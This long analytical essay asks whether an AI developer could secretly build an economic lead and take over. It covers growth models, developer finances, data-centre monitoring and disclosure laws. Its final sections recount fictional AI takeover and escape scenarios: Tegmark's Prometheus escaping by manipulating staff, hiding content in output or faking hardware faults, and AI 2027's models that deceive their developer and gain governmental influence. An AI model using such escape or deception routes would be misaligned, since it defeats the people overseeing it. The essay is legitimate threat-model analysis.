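Most of these numbers are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and counted how often its income reached 100 times the follower's, or 99% of their combined income, within 20 years.

| Head start | Gap closes (fast capital) | Gap closes (slow capital) | Hundredfold gap (fast capital) | Hundredfold gap (slow capital) |
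|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more likely but barely changes how often the gap closes. In the remaining runs, the lead grows only a little, and after 20 years the leader is on average about 30% richer.

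These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and every positive value means that the technology lead feeds itself, so about 62% of the runs, or around 2,500, had an intelligence explosion built in. Of those, 1,942 (78%) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. Runs with an intelligence explosion therefore make up 96% of those that reached a hundredfold gap. Someone who thinks an explosion of this kind has a 10% chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%.

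To get the upper limit of 0.50, Sytsma assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after others copy its work. He also assumed that only the leader automates its research, but several developers now use AI to speed up theirs.

The 82 runs are still important because the leader becomes extremely dominant in them even though its technology leaks steadily to the follower. In 80 of them, the leader wins by reinvesting its income in hardware. The loop between deployment and learning produces this result on its own in only two runs, because a leader that deploys more and more AI soon runs short of computers.

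Even the model's explosive runs take about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, which is slower than the takeover scenarios. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AI system Agent-5 wins over the US government within months. The model also assumes that AI can replace people in any job and does what its operators intend, so it can represent only endings in which humans direct the AI.

### Slowing the leader down

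Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower's side respond once the leader was five times as rich. One response, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that stop the leader from turning its income into new hardware. Another, "ecosystem containment", is meant to limit the leader's sales abroad through technical standards, government purchasing rules and lists of trusted suppliers.

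| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Chip controls work well against a leader that depends on buying hardware, but they do little against one whose AI improves itself, because they don't affect the main source of its lead. Where strong denial fails, it delays the hundredfold gap by 1.3 years in runs with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years in runs without one. Starting earlier helps most in the runs with an explosion, where strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if it begins while the gap is still small.

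The figures without an explosion come from only about 80 runs. Sytsma represented each policy by changing the model's numbers directly, for instance by cutting μ by a fifth. A government can use the results to see which kind of lead it could stop with chip controls, but not whether it could carry out controls that strong.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought gives a simpler argument that an economic lead could grow. In recent history, countries have grown at a roughly constant percentage rate. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output, and growth may keep accelerating. A lead in output would then widen in the same way as a lead in AI research.

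Take two economies on the same path, with the follower one year behind. If both grow by 10% a year, the leader is always 1.1 times as large. Now let growth accelerate so that the leader's first doubling takes five years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
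| 8 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 |

The follower never falls more than a year behind, but by the end the leader produces over 90% of their combined output. Forethought's own example starts two countries at the same time with economies of different sizes. The two setups are equivalent because the smaller country follows the larger one's path after a delay.

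With a one-year lead, the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's equals the factor by which the leader's economy grew over the past year. To reach a ratio of 99 to 1, the leader's economy would have to grow 99-fold in a year, doubling about every eight weeks. At the one-year doubling time that Forethought expects soon after AGI, the ratio would be only 2 to 1.

Trade weakens the argument further. Countries outside the United States produce about three quarters of world output, and they could outgrow the US by trading among themselves. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind. It thinks the US could reach that share because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable shift would take the US to about 70%. But no country makes everything it needs. If the US cut itself off, for example,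 it would have to rediscover how to build the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Forethought thinks a country might accept even a fall in output to a third of its previous level if its economy were doubling fast enough to recover within weeks.

Forethought finds copying the hardest objection to answer. A follower can take apart the leader's robots or train its own AI on the answers of the leader's AI. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the US, so AI companies would make the most money by helping foreign factories produce better machines. In Forethought's example, German workers follow an American AI's instructions to build robots with German equipment. If several AI companies compete for that business, the German firms may keep most of the gain, and the robots that build the next robots will be in Germany. Stopping this would take a large effort by the US government,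 against the interests of US exporters.

The winners would also have reason to distrust one another. If 100 people each controlled 1% of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country would have a government to stop its regions from breaking away.

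Its second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have an economy vastly larger than today's. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of this energy, and then its share would not rise. But the claim could make a temporary lead permanent. A lead based on technology alone would end once the leader ran out of things to discover and the others caught up. If the leader had also claimed most of the energy, the others would still have much less of it after their technology caught up.

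### What changes for a company

Forethought points out that a company has one advantage over a country in keeping an economic lead. It can refuse any sale that would help its rivals, whereas a country contains many firms that want to sell to foreigners.

In most other ways, a single developer is in a worse position than a national economy. When an American developer pays an American chipmaker, the money stays in the American economy, where it can pay for more hardware, but the developer no longer has it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to the Omega Team's two dollars, but Anthropic has many other expenses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating profit of 11% on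 an adjusted basis, but a loss of $567 million on an unadjusted one. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue.

In Sytsma's model, a leader grows by reinvesting its income. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has much income left to reinvest, so investors and suppliers are paying for their growth, and are willing to do so at present. OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. But even if Anthropic could exchange all its shares for productive capital at that valuation, it would own about 0.35% of the world's $400 trillion total.

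Suppliers can also charge more when a developer badly needs what they sell. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Part of what a developer gains from better AI therefore goes to the companies that make chips and run data centres. Electricity suppliers can raise their prices too, and skilled researchers can demand higher pay or accept a better offer from a rival, taking what they know with them.

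### Many companies behind one AI

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers make nearly every important decision until the government joins in. A real developer would need the continued cooperation of many more people. Investors have to approve the next round of funding, cloud companies have to build the data centres, and chipmakers have to reserve factory capacity for the order. Other firms have to fit the AI into hospitals, banks and warehouses before it earns much there. On this view, many companies build advanced AI together, even if only one trains the model, and the others would notice and object if the developer stopped selling its AI and used all its chips for research.

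Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computers, some of them from competitors, which gives those competitors an unusually direct way of stopping a takeover: they could cut off access. Google, which develops rival models, and Amazon both supply Anthropic. Anthropic has also agreed to pay xAI, another rival, up to $15 billion a year to use its Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one.

However, the partners might not use their power that way. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Microsoft's support helped him return within days, which strengthened his position relative to the board. Partners who expect to get very rich if a developer succeeds have a reason to help it, and a secretive developer could tell them only what would keep their support.

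AI developers and their suppliers also depend on each other. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes a filing that lists $900.9 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About half, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current revenue rate of $81 billion a year. These contracts keep rivals from using the same computers and give suppliers a strong interest in Anthropic's survival. They also mean that Anthropic cannot stop serving customers to concentrate on research unless someone else covers the payments.

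A developer far enough ahead might escape some of these ties. Its AI could design chips, run a sales department and write the software that hospitals and banks need. But until new factories and power stations were ready, it would still depend on the owners of existing ones.

### Whether competition keeps prices down

FutureSearch's route to $100 billion for OpenBrain included research agents at $20,000 a month. A developer can charge that only while nobody else offers a similar agent for less. Prices were falling in late 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery against Anthropic. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine office tasks, at half the price of two of its other models.

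Noah Smith of Noahpinion once wondered whether AI would become like solar power or air travel, industries that matter enormously but make very little profit. He later became less sure. In cybersecurity, a bank whose attackers use the best AI can't safely defend itself with the second best, so both sides keep paying for the top model. Smith expects the same in financial trading and lawsuits. Even a small lead could earn a lot in this kind of work, but it earns almost nothing in transcription or data entry, where customers only need the AI to be good enough.

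The fight between attackers and defenders doesn't by itself produce a single winner, though. Two developers with equally good models would both have customers, and each would have to keep its price near the other's.

### Where the developers stand

Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious candidates for the part of OpenBrain. Their latest figures are:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | About $81 billion (end of October 2026) | About $50 billion (end of November 2026) |
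| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Computing power, end of 2025 | At least 1 million H100s | About 1.7 million H100s |

(The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a unit for comparing different kinds of AI hardware.)

OpenAI's run rate is disputed. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported at the end of September that annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts it at about $50 billion both then and two months later. The lower figure fits better with quarterly revenue of $10 billion, which comes to $40 billion a year. Part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also comes from a difference in accounting. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, explain that when a customer buys the companies'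 AI through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own share.

So far neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's lead in income has been self-reinforcing. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning about 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, roughly the same ratio as in the second quarter. In Sytsma's terms, the follower overtook the leader within a year, and the new leader has not clearly widened the gap since.

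OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining on everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the two together used 15 to 20%. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, the total was probably less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and to other uses. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional developer OpenBrain has 20% in August 2027.

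OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two developers together started with 20% of the world's computing power and grew at OpenAI's pace, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to grow fourfold a year would then require AI investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy.

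### How soon half the world economy?

An economically dominant developer would need something like half of the world's $120 trillion economy. The time it takes to get from today's revenue to $60 trillion depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years from $65 billion (July 2026) | Years from $81 billion (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Anthropic's trend since it first reached $1 billion | 3.0 | 2.9 |
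| 3.4-fold | OpenAI's trend since it first reached $1 billion | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 2.4-fold | Anthropic from the end of July to the end of October 2026 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| 1.7-fold | Anthropic's target of $190–200 billion for 2028 | 13.0 | 12.5 |

The first two rates come from Epoch AI, which fitted them to past revenue to estimate when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. It warns that such high rates usually fall as companies grow, and that both companies expected slower growth in 2026. Anthropic had told investors to expect fourfold growth or less, but its revenue then grew ninefold in ten months, from $9 billion to $81 billion, so the company's own forecasts are not a reliable guide either.

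Most of that jump came early in the year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

You and Bye offer two readings of the past year. Coding agents may have become good enough to sell in late 2025 and set off a single burst of growth, much as ChatGPT did three years earlier. If so, growth will slow once most programmers have an agent. Alternatively, each new ability may start another burst, with office work following programming, then something else. By a calculation they call very naive, the two companies' combined revenue would match the present world economy in about six years if it kept tripling.

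A tenfold growth rate would soon run into a shortage of computers. At $1.70 of revenue per dollar of computing, $60 trillion of revenue would require about $35 trillion of computing a year, about 35 times what the AI industry invests now. To avoid the shortage, Anthropic would have to earn far more from each chip, which is difficult while OpenAI is cutting prices.

Customer demand also limits how fast a developer can grow. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, reports that Anthropic planned to tell investors that all the work its AI could do is worth more than $30 trillion a year. The technology analyst Fred Hickey called the claim absurd, since the figure nearly equals the annual output of the United States. Even a company that captured all of a $30 trillion market would be only halfway to $60 trillion. To get there within three years, a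 developer would have to sell to almost every industry. Other firms would have little time to build products around its AI, so the AI would probably have to do most jobs unaided.

Revenue also overstates a company's share of the economy. The $120 trillion counts only value added, which is a company's revenue minus what it pays other companies for supplies. Some of the money a bank pays a software firm may go on to Anthropic, then Amazon, then Nvidia, and each of the four recipients counts it as revenue. Anthropic spends 59 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing, so its value added is at most 41 cents per dollar. At a run rate of $81 billion, that is about $33 billion a year, or less than 0.03% of the world economy.

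This correction delays the dates in the table only slightly. If Anthropic kept adding 41 cents per dollar, it would reach half of the world's value added about five months later at tenfold growth and about nine months later at 3.4-fold growth. It could shorten the delay by making its own chips and electricity, but it would first have to build the factories and power stations.

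## Secrecy: whether a developer could hide its lead

No company could earn half of the world's income unnoticed. But a company might have a much better AI than its rivals for months before outsiders found out, and until then they would have no particular reason to copy, regulate or stop it.

In a fast-takeover scenario, the developer may need to hide up to four things: that the AI exists, how capable it is, what it does, and who owns the firms it runs.

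| Story | Its existence | Its ability | Its activities | Ownership of its firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0*, prelude | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| *Superintelligence* | Known to its developer | Hidden, even from its developer | Hidden, even from its developer | Not specified |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Public after release | Hidden, even from its developer | Hidden, even from its developer | Hidden from the people it pays |
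| *AI 2027* | Public, except for the newest models | Hidden for months | Partly public, but the AI hides its own plans from its developer | Public |

The Omega Team has to keep all four secrets for years, using shell companies, invented film suppliers and a disinformation campaign. In the other three stories the AI deceives its own developer, at least for a time, so the developer could publish everything it knew and still mislead outsiders.

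### A gap of a few months

OpenBrain, the developer in *AI 2027*, needs much less secrecy than the Omega Team. Everyone knows that it builds AI, sells it and has huge data centres. It only has to keep the public a few months behind on how good its best model is. The public gets a smaller version of Agent-3 about four months after OpenBrain builds the full model, and learns about Agent-4 from a leak about a month after OpenBrain builds it.

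Gaps of that length are not unusual, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. In the story, though, OpenBrain is moving so fast in September that a public one month behind has missed about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain also has a respectable excuse for secrecy. Safety researchers had long warned that AI able to automate AI research was especially dangerous, mainly because people might be unable to keep up with it, and OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not telling the public.

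### Why outsiders might not notice

A developer can use an AI without releasing it, which is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two reasons why developers may come to prefer this. An AI that can do the work of AI researchers, a developer's scarcest staff, may be worth more inside the company than on sale. Competitors can also use a released model in their own research. The company Safe Superintelligence has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it will probably not release any earlier system.

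Few people need to know about such a system. At OpenBrain, 200 employees know what Agent-2 can do. Of these, 140 work on making it more capable and only 10 are on the alignment team, which tries to give it the right goals. In May the government requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will talk. Losing them does the company little harm because AI already does so much of the work.

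Automation could make a secret much easier to keep. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With 250 people, roughly the number of employees and officials in the story, the chance of a year without a leak is about 8%. With 20 people it is 82%. (The 1% is only an illustration, and people are more likely to leak something that frightens them.)

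Stix and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion inside a company could let a few people gather power undetected and unconstrained. Outsiders could miss it because they usually watch for new buildings and chips, which better software doesn't need. The group could also face no constraints, since regulators work slowly and an AI workforce doesn't go on strike. In one of their examples, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually start using it for their own ends, which takes fewer people and leaves less paperwork than an ordinary corporate plot.

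Their worked example of fast progress is an AI that raises the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to ninefold, which fits two years of progress into one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress sped up 1.9 times is close to that doubling, although it covers more than algorithms. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's acceleration largely from its own publications and from METR, to which Anthropic had given access, and this lends some support to the claim that a developer could hide its lead.

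The argument that a developer could gain power in secret is weaker. Stix and colleagues expect a company with such a lead to outcompete human businesses in almost any industry it enters, but its competitors would notice when they started losing customers. The company could hide its research progress for longer than its use of the results.

### Models that developers kept to themselves

Stix and colleagues found only limited public evidence about internal deployment. The first four rows of this table come from their report, and the last from METR's assessment of Anthropic:

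| AI system | Time before release | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 6 months | OpenAI disclosed it |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine | More than a year, from late 2022 to early 2024 | OpenAI disclosed it |
| An Anthropic model said to match ChatGPT | Existed by May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out | An employee's statement to a journalist |
| Meta's TestGen-LLM, used on code for Instagram and Facebook | Internal use only | A research paper |
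| Three Anthropic models finished between July and October 2026 | At least three months for the oldest, as of 5 November | METR's assessment |

A developer can have a benign reason for holding a model back. OpenAI, for example, used an early version of Voice Engine for safety research. But in four of the five cases, outsiders learned of the system from the developer or from people it cooperated with. The table also leaves out any system that a developer has kept secret, so it cannot show how long the longest gaps are.

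Letting evaluators work inside a company is the most direct way for outsiders to learn what models it has. After working inside Anthropic, METR could tell the public, despite redactions, that the company had better models than the ones it sold. But METR needed Anthropic's consent, and a developer planning a takeover would be unlikely to agree to such an arrangement.

### What a data centre reveals

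A leading developer cannot easily hide its computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, where Amazon houses computers for Anthropic, as the largest site in November 2026. The computing equipment there could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. xAI's Colossus 2 came second with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, came third with about 824 MW. At Epoch's standard estimate of $38 billion per 1,000 MW, New Carlisle would have cost about $39 billion.

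Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers arrive at such figures without entering the data centres. They start with news reports, company announcements and satellite pictures. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the area for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of large cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation.

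The researchers then count the cooling units and their fans, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat that the cooling units have to remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a capacity of about 212 MW. Permits are often available because backup generators burn diesel and owners need permission to pollute the air.

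This method can also produce large errors. Epoch's first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1,500 MW, far too much for its size, because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. They expect about 80% of their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for New Carlisle means between about 740 and 1,450 MW.

Epoch's database covered only about 46% of the world's AI computing power in December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are harder to find, and about ten of them would match New Carlisle. A very rich developer could perhaps spread its computers over many small sites, but each would still need land, electricity, permits and chips. The Omega Team instead builds massive sites and uses shell companies to hide who owns them, but the buildings would still be visible to satellites.

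Companies as well as governments can monitor a developer's data center construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar tracking model that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies, so a developer's rivals can buy estimates of how fast it is building.

But outsiders can learn little about what happens inside a building from its size. The agreements between developers and the companies that rent them computers are often secret, and a satellite picture of Colossus 1 would not show that xAI had rented it to Anthropic. It also would not show an AI starting to do the research. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 takes about 6% of OpenBrain's computing power. Outsiders whose estimates may be off by 40% could not detect a change that small, and the site's capacity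 would stay the same anyway.

Observers can therefore tell from data centres which companies could be having an intelligence explosion, but not whether one has started. This makes scenarios in which an unknown company overtakes everyone less plausible, unless its AI needs far less computing power than today's. It is only a weak objection to *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is already famous.

### Money, staff and spies

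Company disclosures, press reports and leaks add to what satellite pictures show. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI checked its estimate of OpenAI's chips against press reports that the company had spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The data centres of the fictional OpenBrain have about 2 gigawatts in late 2025, so outsiders had already estimated the computing capacity of a real company of roughly the same size.

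Chip purchases at this scale are also hard to hide. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s when chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million in total. A secret buyer matching that would have needed about one in twelve of all the AI chips sold by then, while competing with known customers for them.

A developer that needs outside money also has to disclose some information to investors. Anthropic, for example, disclosed its huge computing commitments as it prepared to list its shares. The Omega Team avoids this by funding itself, but the films it sells attract attention. In the version in Nautilus, when the films become a sensation, people start to speculate that the team has a powerful AI, and it has to hire spokespeople and real screenwriters to support its cover story. A developer that keeps its AI to itself can avoid this attention, but it gives up the income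 from selling the AI's work.

Employees can give a secret away without meaning to. OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies, and many of its research ideas are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Stealing the model itself means moving several terabytes of data, which is much easier to detect. An AI monitoring the network detects the theft of Agent-2, but a spy keeps passing research ideas to Beijing for months afterwards.

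In the AI 2027 scenario, China knows the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 by August 2027, while Britain, an American ally, has only just been told anything useful. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment to mean only external deployment. Secrecy in this scenario does more to keep the public and friendly governments from responding than to stop a determined rival from catching up.

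### What the law makes developers disclose

Like OpenBrain, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines deployment narrowly, as making a model available to someone outside the company. Earlier that year, however, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and found that most could be read as covering internal use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most duties begin when a developer releases a system, and the developer has to disclose very little before then.

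The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential, and the office may show them only to staff who need to see them.

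If OpenBrain followed the three-month schedule, California might receive a summary covering Agent-2 by April 2027. At its September pace, OpenBrain would make about thirteen years of ordinary progress in the thirteen weeks between summaries.

The summaries might also leave out the most important information about a human-led takeover. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or an AI escaping its developer's control. An assessment might therefore mention signs that Agent-4 was working against OpenBrain, but it could omit an obedient AI that was making its owner rich enough to dominate the economy, because that would not count as a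 catastrophic risk.

The duty to send summaries applies only to companies that train very large models and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that kept its AI to itself and sold nothing would be exempt. A new company that grew like the Omega Team's film business would also be exempt until at least the following January, even though it would by then be earning $500 million every five days.

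SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to newspapers, so the person who leaks the Agent-4 memo to the *New York Times* could not rely on it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its rule on internal use closely follows California's. The act includes a similar duty to send summaries to a state office every three months, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Developers must also say whether a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, involved internal use.

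In the European Union, the main duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer that builds a model into its own system can avoid them if it uses the model purely for internal processes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption applies only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights, and does not involve a model with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful models. On this reading, a leading developer could not escape the rules just by keeping its best model in house.

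Apollo Research points out a possible way around this. The law applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market and does not directly mention putting them into service, so a developer could argue that using one internally does not trigger the duties. The law also exempts research and training before deployment. An American developer may not need these arguments, since OpenBrain keeps European regulators uninformed by not deploying its best models in Europe.

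## Command: whom the AI obeys

Even a developer that hides its lead from everyone gains nothing from it unless the AI does what the developer wants. Takeover scenarios depend on an assumption about whom the AI obeys, which readers can easily miss because most of the plot is the same under each assumption. The AI may obey its developer, obey one person inside the developer and deceive the rest, or only appear to obey until it no longer has to.

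| Assumption | *Life 3.0* | *AI 2027* | Who rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI obeys its developer | Prelude | Slowdown ending | The Omega Team; a committee of executives and officials |
| The AI obeys one person or a small clique | The chief executive has a tyrant's aims | Some committee members consider it, but nobody tries | That person or clique |
| The AI only appears to obey | Prometheus escapes | Race ending | The AI |

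Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) reduces an AI takeover to three steps: build human-level AI, use it to create superintelligence, then "use or unleash" the result. Because the last step comes after the redesigns and the first sales, these can happen whether the superintelligence is eventually used or unleashed.

### Obeying one person

In his fourth chapter, Tegmark returns to the prelude and supposes that the chief executive secretly had a dictator's goals all along. Prometheus is as obedient as before. Tegmark notes that human police sometimes refuse to carry out an atrocity, but an automated force would not. The chief executive would not need the other Omegas either, although he had picked them for their idealism.

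If an AI obeys whoever holds it, control of it can also change suddenly. In another of Tegmark's variants, armed agents storm the headquarters and seize Prometheus on behalf of the government, or of a foreign state or competitor posing as the government.

*AI 2027* describes how a few executives and security staff could secretly train OpenBrain's AIs to be loyal to them while the AIs still appeared to obey the company and the government. In the slowdown ending, nobody does this, partly because potential plotters fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. By then, OpenBrain's staff can also read its AI's reasoning, which would reveal a hidden loyalty just as it would reveal a hidden plan.

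At first, the AI's written rules are vague about who gives the orders, though they seem to put the company's leadership at the top. The committee changes this so that orders it has formally approved outrank those of individual project leaders, and every member can read what the others have asked the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore have to add several rules to an obedient AI to keep its own bosses from misusing it.

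### How Prometheus gets out

The Omegas do not know what Prometheus will want after redesigning itself, so they keep it off the internet and restrict its output to messages and documents sent to a computer they control. This works in the prelude, but Tegmark thinks that in reality Prometheus would very probably escape, and he retells the story from its point of view to explain why.

Prometheus might try to escape even if it isn't hostile. Suppose the team has told it to help humanity flourish as fast as possible. Tegmark compares its position to that of the last adult alive, locked in a cell by five-year-olds who want help running the world. The adult may wish the children well and still try to get out, because teaching them through the bars how to grow food is painfully slow. Prometheus has the same reason to leave, and a slow plan would also give outsiders more time to stop it.

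Tegmark argues that an AI might not stay loyal to the people who gave it its goal, even if it understands why they did so. He points out that people evolved a sex drive because it leads to children, yet people who understand this still use contraception.

The argument depends on what kind of goal the AI has. An AI that cared only about its current task, or whose goal included staying under the team's direction, would not have this reason to escape. Tegmark assumes that Prometheus pursues a single overriding goal for years, and the team in his scenario has also made that goal urgent.

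Tegmark then describes several ways Prometheus could get out. It could manipulate a grieving member of the team, hide something in output too plentiful for anyone to check, recruit a customer, or fake a hardware fault. In the last variant, the Omegas release it deliberately because they are confident that its goals match theirs. Requiring two people to be present at all times would help against manipulation, but Tegmark points out that Prometheus could offer people so much that a whole group might change sides.

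Once outside its confinement, Prometheus follows much the same business plan. It starts with no money, computers or staff and earns its first million within a day on Mechanical Turk, which is too fast given the real site's turnover. It then moves to rented computers and starts selling the games the team had given up. It hires human spokespeople who believe they have many human colleagues, though Prometheus simulates nearly everyone they meet on video calls.

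The AI also has to keep its own parts, which run on computers all over the world, from rebelling. Tegmark doesn't claim to know how large a system one AI could keep under its control.

### What confinement costs

The escaped Prometheus takes in $250 million from games in its first week, or about $36 million a day. The Omegas' streaming site takes up to a month to reach $10 million a day. By this measure, confining Prometheus cuts the team's early income by more than 70%.

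The Omegas severely restrict what they sell. They even wipe and reinstall their Mechanical Turk programs after each job so that the programs cannot learn from one job to the next. This is fine for transcription but would rule out agents, which have to remember what a customer wants and use other software. Agents were the largest source of income in FutureSearch's projection for OpenAI. The Omegas also refuse to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control, so their new hardware has to wait for human engineers.

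Real developers face a milder form of the same choice. Anthropic's agents spend most of their time waiting for people, so a developer can get more work out of them by requiring human input less often. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up research speed for control. It replaces Agent-4, which makes AI research go 70 times as fast, with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read but which makes research go only 20 times as fast. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent as a result.

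Confinement is burdensome and protects the Omegas less than they think. In its first week Prometheus gives them a detailed plan for growing the business, and later it tells them whom to bribe and chooses the politicians they support. In the *Nautilus* version they treat it as a perfect oracle. If it were only appearing to obey, it could steer them through its advice while still confined.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think an AI is more likely to gain power by being given it than by escaping. An AI that breaks out risks discovery, whereas one that stays where it is and makes itself useful can wait for people to give it more authority. In their scenario, Agent-5 gains influence over the American government this way.

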